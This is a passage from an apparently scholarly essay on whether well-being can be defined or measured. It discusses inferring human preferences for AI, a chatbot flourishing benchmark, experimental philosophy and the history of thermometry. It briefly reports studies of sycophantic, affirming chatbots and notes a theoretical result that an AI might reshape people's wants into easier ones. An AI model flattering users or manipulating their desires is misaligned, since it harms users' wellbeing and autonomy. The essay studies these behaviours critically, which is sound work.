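In the first row she is rational and likes cake. In the second she is perfectly anti-rational and prefers fruit. In the third she doesn't care. A machine designed to help her would bring her cake if it relied on the first row and fruit if it relied on the second. Watching her choose between soup and salad would not show which row is correct, because an anti-rational person with the opposite preference would make the same choice as a rational one.

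Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. So even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour does not rule out anything she might want. Whatever a machine does on her behalf, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

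### Why simplicity doesn't help

When data fit many theories, scientists often prefer the simplest. The obvious remedy here is likewise to choose the simplest pair, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

This does not rule out the anti-rational diner. Adding what amounts to two minus signs to a program for any planner and reward function gives a program for their opposites, so the opposite pair is almost exactly as simple as the original.

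Any pair must contain enough information to generate the person's behaviour, so none can be much simpler than a description of the behaviour itself. The pair in the third row of the table, a planner that ignores rewards and a reward of zero for everything, contains almost nothing else, so it is close to the simplest pair possible. Armstrong and Mindermann expect the pair that most people would consider reasonable to be much more complicated, because it must specify all of someone's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to include the size of that difference for each person.

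This last claim is supported by an argument, not a proof. The argument relies partly on people disagreeing about which choices are irrational, and partly on nobody who has looked for a simple theory of human rationality having found one. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the reasonable pair had the shortest description. But the designer would already have to know which pair was reasonable. In any case, the minus signs are enough to show that the machine can't use simplicity to decide whether to bring cake or fruit.

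Nobody seriously thinks the diner is perfectly anti-rational, but the problem also arises when both readings are believable. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls rather than folding. She may want his money and have worked out that he probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the unlikely cards. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but she is acting rationally under either one, given what she believes about his hand.

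### From what people want to what is good for them

As in the argument about criteria, even perfect data fit rival hypotheses, so something besides the data has to decide between them. Armstrong and Mindermann call what must be added "normative assumptions" and describe their result as an instance of Hume's problem of deriving "ought" from "is".

But the comparison with Hume is misleading. Whether Alice wants money or Bob is a fact about her psychology, which someone could know without having any opinion about what she ought to want or which would be better for her. The result also applies only to evidence from behaviour. If Alice were a computer program, a researcher who knew what the parts of its code stood for might be able to tell from the code whether it estimated Bob's hand from the cards or from his manner. The argument about criteria, by contrast, applies to every kind of evidence,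 including Alice's own sincere and accurate account of what she wants.

So a machine that had learned exactly what people want would still need to learn what is good for them. Suppose it learned that Rawls's mathematician wants to count blades of grass. It could help him by finding him more lawns, or by interesting him in something else. If a desire theory is true, it should find him more lawns, but it couldn't learn from his behaviour that a desire theory is true. Someone could solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem completely without settling the dispute between hedonists and perfectionists.

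### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

People work out what their friends want all the time, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They suggest building a minimal set of such assumptions into machines.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose one candidate, resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention, so many apparent errors are reasonable shortcuts. Someone who acts out of habit, for example, may be saving herself the effort of planning. A machine that assumed this could infer people's goals even from plans that failed, and could give more weight to decisions they had thought about for longer. The assumption also gives a reason to reject the hypothesis that the diner is anti-rational, since she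 would then be putting mental effort into getting what she doesn't want.

Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply. They also objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not. That objection applies to versions that judge our shortcuts by how well they served our ancestors, but a machine could assume that people pursue their own goals efficiently without assuming anything about evolution. Resource rationality therefore seems a promising answer to the question of what people want. It is the kind of added assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said was necessary, so it does not refute their original result. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues welcome the connection it makes between people's preferences and how they would act if they were more thoughtful and informed. But that moves from what people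 actually want towards what they would want if they were better informed, and saying that the informed wants matter more requires a value judgment.

Mathematicians have also asked when behaviour identifies a single reward function, given an assumption about the planner. If the diner obeys the Boltzmann formula and we know that β is 1, we can calculate exactly how much more she values cake from how often she chooses it. If people always choose optimally, a machine that could watch them in every possible environment could resolve the ambiguities that matter. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite later work which found that ambiguities remain even for simple reward functions, and they add that the problem gets worse if people can value whole sequences of events. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may like apples more, or may value buying exactly that sequence of fruit and nothing else.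 Researchers can use results like these to decide what to observe once they have assumed a planner, but they need some other basis for that assumption.

### Who should choose the standard?

Some AI researchers hoped that learning from examples would save them from choosing values themselves. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, replies that someone still has to decide whose behaviour the machine should learn from, and whether to include sociopaths. Gabriel also argues that people's choices are a poor guide to what is good for them, because people can be ignorant or addicted, or may have adapted to deprivation. In 2024, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* reported an emerging consensus that preferences revealed by behaviour are not enough.

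Gabriel considers having machines promote people's well-being instead. He thinks this has much to recommend it, partly because such a machine would not help people harm themselves, and partly because disagreement about well-being is relatively narrow. Disagreement is narrow about health and safety, but less so about the careers and relationships that people discuss with chatbots. Gabriel also objects that well-being isn't the only thing that matters, since stealing may be in someone's interest and still be wrong. He concludes that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different beliefs can endorse, rather than to find the true moral theory.

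Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also look for agreement, but they want different standards for different roles, negotiated by everyone with a stake in them. People could agree that a tutoring program should refuse to write a pupil's essay, even if the pupil wants it to, without agreeing on a theory of well-being. The question of what well-being is would probably be harder to avoid when writing rules for a general-purpose assistant, because those rules have to cover cases where pleasing the user is a bad way of helping her. As with the British statistics office's consultation, agreement on the rules would not make them correct.

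### A benchmark for flourishing

In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) turned a list of goods into a test for chatbots and scored 28 language models on 1,229 questions. The company Gloo directed the research, working with Valkyrie Intelligence and contributors from Biblica, a Bible publisher. Six of the test's seven dimensions are the headings of VanderWeele's flourishing index, including finances. The researchers added the seventh, "Faith and Spirituality".

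VanderWeele regards belonging to a religious community as a pathway to flourishing, not one of its main components. Hilliard and colleagues report this, but say they added faith to their benchmark because research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, shows that people with an active church life tend to flourish more in other ways. That finding supports treating faith as a cause or indicator of flourishing, but not as part of it. Their better reason is that, for many religious people, communion with God is central to what flourishing means. This supports counting faith for those people, but the benchmark counts it in everyone's score.

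The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores (the seventh root of their product), so low scores reduce it more than they would reduce an ordinary average. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 out of 100 overall but only 43 for faith. Without faith, its overall score would be 78. All 28 models scored lowest on faith, so leaving it out would raise every model's overall score.

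Other criteria would also change the order of the models. On happiness alone, the smaller o3-mini came first with 72, although it scored only 61 overall, and o3 fell to joint seventh with 68. A hedonist and a perfectionist who trusted the scores would therefore pick different models as the best.

They have reasons not to. More than three quarters of the questions have fixed correct answers, and many come from existing exams, including academic philosophy for "Meaning" and world religions for "Faith". Other language models, playing experts such as financial professionals, graded the free-text answers against a list of yes-or-no criteria. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether answers agree with research on flourishing, and that only a study over time could show whether the advice helps people flourish.

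### Immediate approval and later outcomes

Several recent studies have followed users over time instead of grading answers. They matter for preference training because raters usually judge answers immediately.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a language model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At one extreme it was warm and chatty and talked as if it had feelings, and at the other it was cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. Participants found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging, by 11 points out of 100 in the first session but only 4 by the twentieth. They did not find these versions more helpful. Participants felt slightly better straight after talking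 to the relationship-seeking versions, but at the end of the month there was no detectable difference in their emotional or social health.

The researchers chose to measure the final result with established questionnaires about depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and social connection. The friendlier versions did not improve scores on these questionnaires, but they did no detectable harm either. A hedonist might still count the small improvements in mood as a benefit, because she values twenty slightly better moments even if they have no lasting effect. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), which used mood as its criterion, found that people felt better after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially about negative topics, but left open whether the improvement lasts.

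A desire theorist would have more trouble with Kirk and colleagues' results, because the chatbots changed what people wanted. People who had used the relationship-seeking versions expressed a stronger wish for future AI companionship, by about 6 points out of 100, even as the conversations became less appealing. The desire theorist would have to decide whether a chatbot that then satisfies that wish has benefited them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's choices from one that shapes what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that a machine uncertain about someone's wants may expect to do better by replacing them with wants that are easier to satisfy.

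In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try a chatbot that affirmed whatever they thought, a neutral one and a challenging one. Of these people, 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the affirming chatbot. In a separate experiment, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with one of these chatbots for three weeks or used none. Afterwards, users of the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one. The chatbot that most people preferred in the first experiment therefore did slightly worse on this measure in the second, although the difference is small and the researchers had registered the measure in advance only as exploratory.

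Here too, the conclusion depends on which outcome the researchers chose. They found no difference in how much time people spent with others, or in how well understood people felt by them. If friendship is good in itself, and these friendships were as good as before, the users may have lost only some satisfaction. Alternatively, the chatbot may have taught them to expect effortless agreement that no friend should provide, so that they rated equally good friends lower because their standard had become worse. Someone who thinks well-being is satisfaction with one's life would care less about why the ratings fell.

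Some outcomes may not concern the user's own good. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes experiments by Myra Cheng and her colleagues in which flattering advice made people less inclined to help others or make amends with them. That is bad for the others, but whether it is also bad for the person who took the advice depends on whether good character is part of well-being, as VanderWeele's index assumes and hedonists deny.

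## Could science discover the nature of well-being?

In all these studies, the researchers had to choose what to count as a good outcome before they began. Chemists, by contrast, didn't have to define water correctly before studying it. People could point to it, collect it and boil it long before chemists discovered that it is H₂O. If well-being also has a nature that inquiry can reveal, researchers could start from clear cases of people doing well and find out what those people have in common. They would judge a theory by how much it explained, which is a standard in every science and not a criterion of well-being. Premise 4 of the argument about criteria would then be false.

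### How samples can fix what a word refers to

In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained how people can talk about a substance without knowing what it is. Roughly, speakers use "water" for whatever has the same underlying nature as the stuff in their lakes and rivers. Descriptions such as "clear" and "drinkable" help them find samples but don't define the word. Similarly, iron pyrite, which prospectors have often mistaken for gold, isn't gold because its composition differs from that of most samples people call gold.

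Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes has a different composition, XYZ. A traveller in 1750 could not have told XYZ from water. Putnam concluded that XYZ wasn't water even then, and that the people of Twin Earth meant something different by "water".

The method works only if most of the samples share a nature. Jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, so "What is jade?" has no single chemical answer. Weeds have even less in common, since all that distinguishes them from other plants is that gardeners don't want them. Philosophers who think that scientists could discover what well-being is have to show that most cases of well-being share a nature, as samples of water do.

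### Railton's informed adviser

Peter Railton thought a person's good has a discoverable basis in the facts. Bishop (2012), in *The Network Theory of Well-Being*, quotes Railton's full definition, which requires an informed version of the person to have complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited imagination, and faultless reasoning about how to achieve his ends. The informed version's advice would still rest on ordinary facts, such as the dehydration of Railton's traveller Lonnie, who craved milk when he needed clear fluids.

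Railton offered this as what he called a reforming definition, not as an account of what people mean by "good for me". Prinzing, in *How to Study Well-Being*, explains that such definitions knowingly depart from the ordinary concept while staying as close to it as possible. Railton thought the departure worthwhile if it helped to explain things. If Lonnie happens to drink clear fluids, he feels better, and the next time he is ill he may want them without knowing why. Trial and error tends to move people's wants towards their interests in this way. An interest that nobody knows about can therefore explain why someone's tastes changed, just as an iron shortage can explain why someone who has never heard of anaemia is tired.

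This is a real explanation, but a hedonist can give an equally good one. Lonnie learned to want clear fluids because they made him feel better, and on the hedonist's view feeling better was the benefit. To prefer Railton's account, we need a reason to care about what a person would want if he were fully informed, even when getting it would bring him no pleasure. Railton's reason was that a person's good must be something that would attract him, at least if he were rational and well informed. Many philosophers find this plausible, but it is a view about value, and Railton did not get it by explaining how people's tastes change.

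### Boyd's clusters of goods

Richard Boyd proposed in 1988 that goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, including friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and recreation. These goods tend to support each other. For example, people who cooperate become friends, and friends find it easier to cooperate. Boyd was writing about moral goodness, but his proposal also suggests how the items on an objective list might belong together.

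He modelled it on biological species. The members of a species share many features, though there may be no single feature that all of them have. The features occur together because some of them make others more likely, or because an underlying process maintains them all. Boyd called such a group a homeostatic property cluster. ("Homeostatic" means self-maintaining, like a body that keeps its temperature steady.) Clusters can have borderline cases in which there is no fact about whether something belongs. If well-being is a cluster, we should not expect a neat definition of it, just as biologists have no neat definition of a tiger.

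Boyd also explained how a word can refer to a cluster that nobody has described correctly. Roughly, a word refers to whatever regulates how people use the word, so that what they say about its referent tends to become more accurate over time. The word "good" could have referred to his cluster long before anyone noticed that its parts were connected.

### Bishop's networks

Bishop applies Boyd's idea to individual lives. Most people would describe someone who is doing well by mentioning a mixture of things. Bishop's example is Felicity, who has a happy relationship, caring friends, a sport she enjoys and satisfying work. Philosophers usually try to say what unites such a list, and Bishop answers that the items are linked by cause and effect. Felicity's optimism helps her succeed at work, and her success makes her more optimistic and more confident with her friends, who in turn support her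 when work goes badly. She has what Bishop calls a positive causal network, made up of feelings, attitudes, traits and successful dealings with the world that sustain one another.

Bishop uses the psychology of friendship as an example. Suppose a woman is in a good mood. In laboratory experiments, people who had been put in a good mood were more likely to start conversations with strangers and confide in them. They also rated candidates in a simulated job interview more highly. Other people respond to this friendliness. Strangers who watched videotapes of happy people's conversations judged the happy people more favourably, and friends and relatives describe happy people as more articulate and self-confident. One review found that people also think them more likely to go to heaven. All this makes it easier for the woman to make and keep friends, who put her in a good mood, and the process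 repeats. A long-term study found that sociable people had more positive feelings and were more satisfied with their lives ten years later.

The circle has no natural starting point, since a sociable temperament or a friend's kindness could start it just as well as a good mood. Bishop admits that his diagram of the network is simplified and that critics could dispute the evidence for any of its arrows, partly because some of the studies found only correlations. He claims only that something like this network exists.

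On Bishop's theory, a person's well-being depends on how strong her positive networks are. A network is stronger if it would last longer and survive in a wider range of plausible circumstances. Making its parts more intense or more numerous usually strengthens it. Bishop also counts fragments, which are states that could play a significant part in such a network for that person. A miserable man who has no network is still better off watching a silent comedy than brooding, because enjoyment is a fragment. Fragments differ from person to person. If Arthur is by nature unable to thrive in anyone's company, having a friend does not in itself make his life better. Hooker would have to disagree, because he counts friendship as good in itself.

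Bishop says he aims to show that his theory fits common sense as well as its rivals do and fits the science better. Philosophers have never agreed about which cases a theory of well-being must get right, so he treats their judgments as fallible evidence. He argues that hedonism is roughly true, because strong networks usually contain a lot of pleasure, and that informed desire theories are roughly true, because sensible people mostly want things that would strengthen their networks. Neither theory explains why psychologists who study well-being investigate optimism, friendship, perseverance and achievement together, but Bishop's does, because it treats them as parts of one system.

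### Starting from vague concepts

Physicists studied light for centuries while they argued about whether it consisted of particles or waves. Prinzing notes that some successful research in psychology also started without much theory. Intelligence is notoriously hard to define, and it would have been naive to try to work out the main dimensions of personality by reflection alone. Psychologists first collected test scores and descriptions of people, and left many of the theoretical questions for later.

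People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which led psychologists to propose a general factor of intelligence. Researchers on well-being could hope for a similar result, and Margolis and colleagues found a general factor behind their five types of well-being. But a general factor depends on which measures the researchers include. Theirs included wealth, beauty, sex and social status. Researchers have to decide whether those belong in a study of well-being, because the statistics only describe the measures they chose.

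The comparison with personality is also imperfect because calling something well-being implies that it is good for people. A psychologist who discovers that sociability, energy and cheerfulness go together can call the combination extraversion without claiming that anyone should want to be an extravert. Prinzing argues that scientists left to themselves will choose concepts that are easy to measure and that correlate with many other things, and he sees no reason to expect these concepts to be the ones that matter most in a life.

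Research can still help defend hedonism. An old objection to it is that eating a peach, finishing a crossword and falling in love have no feeling in common, so there is no such thing as pleasure and well-being can't consist in it. According to Prinzing, research on emotion seems to show that pleasant experiences do share something. That removes the objection, but it doesn't show that whatever they share is the only thing good for people.

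### Does choosing the samples choose the criterion?

Prinzing imagines researchers who collect samples of well-being as chemists collect samples of water. They study people who almost everyone agrees are living good lives, and find that high life satisfaction distinguishes them most. He thinks it would still be reasonable to wonder whether there is more to living well than being satisfied. He quotes the philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, who observed that we do not defer to scientists about what is good or just the way we do about natural substances.

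Naturalists, who think value is part of the natural world, can object that this example is too easy. People stopped wondering what water is because its composition explains why it freezes, boils and dissolves salt. They would have kept wondering if chemists had found only that all the samples were wet. Similarly, if researchers found one condition that explained why the people in their samples were cheerful, healthy, loved and successful, the question about well-being might seem less pressing.

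The choice of samples would still matter. If one team studied contented people and another studied people with great achievements, each might find a condition that explains its own samples very well. Maslow's study of self-actualising people had this problem, since he included Beethoven and left out Napoleon.

Naturalists reply that the first samples need not be perfect, because scientists can correct them. Chemists removed pyrite from the samples of gold, and psychologists could likewise discover that some apparently successful people are not doing well. But chemists could do this because most of the samples had the same composition and pyrite had a different one. If contented people mostly have one condition and high achievers another, the data don't show which group to exclude. Bishop allows for this kind of failure, saying that well-being might turn out not to exist as a single condition,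 just as caloric, the fluid that heat was once thought to be, turned out not to exist. He reasonably thinks that investigation should decide this, but the example of weeds suggests another way the search could fail. Weeds exist, and people have good reasons to distinguish them from other plants, but those reasons come from what people want in their gardens.

### Networks that keep a bad life going

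Each causal link in Bishop's friendship network can also have a negative counterpart. A man in a low mood avoids his friends, his friends stop calling, and he feels worse. Byrd (2019) argues that causal networks give a good account of depression and other kinds of ill-being. This supports the general network approach, but it also means that a network is not well-being just because it sustains itself.

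Bishop therefore requires a network to be positive, which means it must contain relatively many states that feel good, lead to states that feel good, or are valued by the person or her culture. *Feelin' Groovy*, a blog post on the theory, uses this requirement to exclude Scrooge, who sullenly and mechanically keeps getting richer. Scrooge's habits may be as stable as Felicity's, so the requirement separates them, not the causal structure. The requirement combines two criteria that hedonists and desire theorists had already proposed, pleasure and people's values.

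Bishop can reply that his account is provisional and only identifies what psychologists have been studying, so that they can learn more about it. That would be a good reply if he were naming a new species. But psychologists also study depression, and their research does not settle which of the two networks is good for people, though psychologists can learn a great deal about both from it once someone has decided.

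Bishop's theory also faces a difficulty with lives that are positive by all of his standards. Haybron's contented slaveholder enjoys his life, and both he and his neighbours value it. If his network is stable, the theory implies that he is doing well. Haybron would accept this, but an Aristotelian would say that what Bishop describes can be present in a bad life as well as a good one.

Bishop's theory counts robustness towards well-being, which causes a problem even in cases that don't involve wickedness. Suppose two sisters have equally pleasant and successful lives until they die at ninety. One of them would have fallen apart if she had lost her job, but she never did. On Bishop's theory her network was weaker, so she seems to have had less well-being than her sister. Most people would say she was just lucky. Bishop could answer that common sense is only part of the evidence. But psychologists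 could learn everything about her fragility without finding out whether it made her life worse.

### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted Putnam's thought experiment to argue against naturalists such as Boyd. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" much as we do, to decide what to do and to judge each other. But suppose our use of these words tracks the consequences of actions, while theirs tracks whether actions conform to certain duties, perhaps because they feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less. If moral words worked like "water", theirs would mean something different from ours. Yet if we said it was right to break a promise to help a stranger and they said it was wrong, we would seem to be disagreeing.

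The same can happen with well-being. Suppose that "doing well" tracks Bishop's networks on Earth, and tracks how fully people develop their capacities on the other planet. We and visitors from that planet consider Sumner's philosopher, who gave up a brilliant, miserable career for an easy and happy life. We say he is doing better than before, and the visitors say he is doing worse. A chemist could settle an argument about water and XYZ by explaining that they are two different liquids. But if someone explained that "doing well" tracks a different property on each planet, we and the visitors would still give the philosopher opposite advice.

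Naturalists have several replies. One is that the visitors have a different psychology, so different things may be good for them, and each group could be right about its own members. This is plausible, especially on Railton's theory, since a visitor's fully informed self might want different things than ours would. But it doesn't address the example, in which both groups are talking about the same man.

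Another reply is that people can disagree even when they mean different things by a word. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue that many disputes are really about how to use a word. Two people may know everything about chess and still argue about whether it is a sport, because a school funds sports. We and the visitors may similarly be arguing about which condition deserves the name "well-being". This explains the disagreement, but we must still choose between the two conditions on other grounds, as premise 4 implies.

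Naturalists could instead say that both groups refer to the same thing and that one of them tracks it badly. They might refer to the same thing because both use the word for what they want for the people they love. Researchers would then have to find out what is worth wanting for someone you love, and they could not do that just by identifying which condition affects how each group talks.

Naturalists could instead dismiss the intuition. People's impressions of what words mean on imaginary planets may be weak evidence, and someone who knew no chemistry might also have thought that the two planets disagreed about water. This reply best preserves the comparison with water. But the example resembles disagreements that already happen on Earth. Hedonists and Aristotelians may well have learned the word "well-being" from different examples, and neither group thinks the other is merely talking about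 something else.

### Do people call the wicked happy?

If researchers need samples, they could find out which lives ordinary people count as going well, instead of relying on philosophers. Experimental philosophers have tested ordinary judgments by asking people questions about short stories.

The experiments by Phillips that Prinzing cited belong to this research. *True Happiness* (Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues, 2017) recruited 593 people, about half of them academics. The researchers described a janitor, a nurse or an uncle who felt good almost every day, rarely felt bad, and was highly satisfied with life. In one version the character was kind. In the other, the janitor stole from students' lockers to buy alcohol, the nurse poisoned sick children, and the uncle raped his niece. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the character was happy. In a later experiment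 with 203 people, the researchers also asked some participants whether the character felt good.

| Statement | Moral character | Immoral character |
|---|---|---|
| "Is happy", when people read about one character | 6.34 | 5.44 |
| "Is happy", when people read about both | 6.48 | 5.63 |
| "Is happy", later experiment | 6.59 | 5.87 |
| "Feels good", later experiment | 6.60 | 6.57 |

Researchers who specialised in happiness showed the same pattern as everyone else. Phillips and colleagues also tested whether participants were just reluctant to say anything nice about immoral people. Some participants watched a video lecture about the drawbacks of happiness, which made them value it less, but morality affected their ratings as much as before. In another experiment, participants rated a violent white supremacist as happier (5.74) than a shallow liar (5.23), which is hard to explain if they were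 only withholding praise. Phillips and colleagues concluded that the ordinary concept of happiness is partly moral.

Kneer and Haybron (2023) reanalysed the data in a draft called *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness* and disagreed. The immoral characters' average ratings were still well above the midpoint, so people did call them happy. Of the participants who read about both characters, 67 per cent rated them equally happy, and for the nurse about 80 per cent did. Many who rated the uncle lower wrote that he must be sick or secretly troubled. Some thought the janitor's drinking showed he was unhappy. These participants may have doubted the story instead of applying a moral concept of happiness. The ratings for "feels good" don't rule this out, because a person can feel good most of the time and still be disturbed.

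Kneer and Haybron therefore wrote two stories about wrongdoing that the character's society approved of. In one, Simon owns a plantation where slaves are treated harshly, while Bernard is a doctor who has cured many people. Both are cheerful, have close families and sleep well. In the other, a warrior tortures outsiders while a trader treats them kindly. About four in five of the 164 participants rated the good and bad characters as equally happy. When Kneer and Haybron asked directly whether "happy" should imply being a good person, about four in five said no.

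### Doing well and having a good life

*The Folk Concept of the Good Life* (Kneer and Haybron, 2024) extends these questions from happiness to well-being. In the study, 283 people rated whether such characters were happy, whether they were "doing well" and whether each "leads a good life". The researchers also added a businessman whose work harms people in a distant country. The effect of bad character on average ratings was 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out the answers were) for happiness, 0.43 for doing well and 1.02 for a good life. Roughly three quarters of participants said that the good and bad characters were equally happy and doing equally well, but only a small minority said that they led equally good lives.

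Kneer and Haybron infer that most people use "a good life" to mean something broader than well-being, covering morality as well as what is good for the person. Heathwood similarly writes that well-being is only one way a life can be good. If this is right, it weakens a common argument for counting virtue as part of well-being. Even if nobody would say that a slaveholder had a good life, this does not show that owning slaves was bad for him.

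The figures for "doing well" are weaker evidence, because that phrase can also mean "prosperous", and Simon is rich. The descriptions also say that Simon takes "great pleasure" in everyday activities and Bernard only "pleasure", which could have hidden a small effect of morality. Kneer and Haybron acknowledge that the result may not generalise to other languages, and that ordinary people may be wrong.

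Other experiments suggest that people's judgments are mixed. *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted*, a blog post, describes an earlier Haybron study about a man who thinks his life is going well when it is going catastrophically. Participants said that he was happy but did not have well-being. Kneer and Haybron later found, in *Happiness and well-being* (2024), that people's use of "happy", "doing well" and "good life" depended far more on a character's state of mind than on his external circumstances. In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* (Masur, Leiter and colleagues, 2024), people treated happiness, satisfied desires and good objective conditions all as parts of well-being. A researcher looking for samples could use these results to exclude very few of the main theories.

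### The experience machine surveys

Nozick's experience machine is the most famous attempt to use people's judgments against a theory of well-being. According to Prinzing, about 80 per cent of people say they would refuse to plug in.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking people to imagine learning that they were already in a machine, which had produced all their experiences, and to choose whether to stay or leave. If people care mainly about being in touch with reality, nearly all should leave. But status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what we are used to, would now favour staying. Dan Weijers tried to remove this bias by asking what would be best for a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half outside it. Prinzing reports that about half of people choose the machine in versions of this kind.

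These surveys show that the usual figure of 80 per cent exaggerates how much people value reality. Weijers's question is also closer to the issue, because a person might refuse to plug in for the sake of her children, and that refusal would not be evidence about her own good. The surveys do not support hedonism either, since about half of people still choose reality. If the experiences in the machine are better, a hedonist has to say that all of these people are mistaken about what is good for them.

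An even split of opinion is useless for finding samples. Bishop compares two men with the same experiences, one in a machine and the other in the real world. A researcher who counts both as doing well will look for what they share, which is in their minds. If she counts only the second, she will look for something that includes his dealings with other people. Asking more people would only show more precisely how many agree with her.

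### What people mean and what is good for them

One could reply that usage decides what words refer to, so the majority can't be wrong about which samples count. If most English speakers used "well-being" only for people in touch with reality, a man in a machine would not have what they call well-being. Experiments are a good way to find out how people use a word, and philosophers who claim to be analysing the ordinary concept should pay attention to the results.

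But a man deciding whether to enter the machine wants to know whether to care about being in touch with reality for its own sake, not what English speakers would call his condition afterwards. If he found that the word for well-being in another language covered people in machines, he wouldn't conclude that the machine was better for those who spoke it. He can learn from the surveys that many people do care, that some of them would care less if they were used to the machine, and that his own reluctance may be partly a fear of change. After discounting that fear, he might or might not still mind losing touch with reality.

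## Revising theories and measures together

As chemists learned more about gold, they corrected which samples they counted as gold, and well-being researchers could try to revise their criterion in the same way. They would need some criterion before they could count anything as evidence, but they could change it once the evidence came in, and after many changes little of the original might be left.

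This reply accepts premises 1 and 2 of the argument about criteria but rejects premise 4, the claim that any test of a criterion needs another criterion. The second criterion could also be provisional, and later findings could correct it. A man who has never baked has to start from somebody else's recipe, but he can alter it after eating the first loaf because he already knows what he likes. If he were unsure how bread ought to taste, he would learn less from the first loaf.

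### The coordination problem

Hersch argues that the science of well-being needs this kind of revision because it faces what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, following the physicist Ernst Mach, called the problem of coordination. To test claims about a quantity, we need a way to measure it. But to know that a procedure measures that quantity and not another, we need a theory of what the quantity is. So we can't settle what the quantity is before we settle what counts as measuring it, or the other way round.

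Physicists had this problem with temperature. We can't see how hot a liquid is, but we can see how far the mercury rises in a thermometer. To work out the temperature from the height of the mercury, we need to know how much mercury expands with each degree. We would already need a thermometer we could trust to discover that by experiment.

### How people came to trust thermometers

In a 2004 book, the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang described how people got out of this circle. *Inventing Temperature*, a set of NYU lecture slides on the book, reproduces many of his figures.

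People first judged temperature by touch. The first instruments, called thermoscopes, could show that one thing was hotter than another, but not by how much. People had reason to trust thermoscopes because the readings mostly agreed with touch, and they could then use the readings to correct it. If you hold one hand in cold water and the other in warm water, then put both into a basin of lukewarm water, it will feel warm to the first hand and cool to the second, but a thermoscope will give a single reading. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. People begin with beliefs they know to be imperfect, use them to build something better, and then use that to correct the original beliefs.

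To put numbers on a thermometer, people needed events that always happen at the same temperature. They chose the melting of ice and the boiling of water, although water can get hotter than its usual boiling point before it boils. Henry Cavendish recommended holding the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. According to other NYU slides, this overheating was also easy to prevent, since ordinary water full of dissolved air boiled normally in a slightly dirty container.

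Deciding how to measure temperatures between the melting point of ice and the boiling point of water was harder than fixing those two points. Suppose we put three thermometers in melting ice and mark 0 on each, then put them in steam and mark 100, and divide each scale evenly. The thermometers agree at 0 and 100, because we made them agree there, but nowhere in between.

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
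|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water to find out which liquid measured temperature correctly in a thermometer. He reasoned that equal amounts of freezing and boiling water should produce a mixture at 40 on his scale, halfway between freezing at 0 and boiling at 80. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol thermometer 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2, so he preferred mercury. But he had assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat whether the water is cold or hot. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. De Luc's test relied on a disputed assumption about heat, much as the psychologist in the invented example would rely on a disputed view of well-being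 if she used life satisfaction to decide how much self-knowledge matters.

Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, assumed much less. He asked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass did not. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other even when he filled them with air at different densities, so he decided to use only air thermometers above 100°C. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out that he had shown the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals but had not proved it correct.

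Regnault's test relied on the principle that a real physical quantity has only one value in a given situation. Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can justify this principle, but that we could not accept as real anything that violated it. Regnault was also lucky, because two types of thermometer might each have passed his test and still disagreed, or no type might have passed.

People had further reason for confidence when different kinds of instruments agreed. According to the NYU slides, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury in 1837 with a thermocouple, which uses an electric current instead of an expanding fluid. He got −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that.

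### Hersch's coherentism

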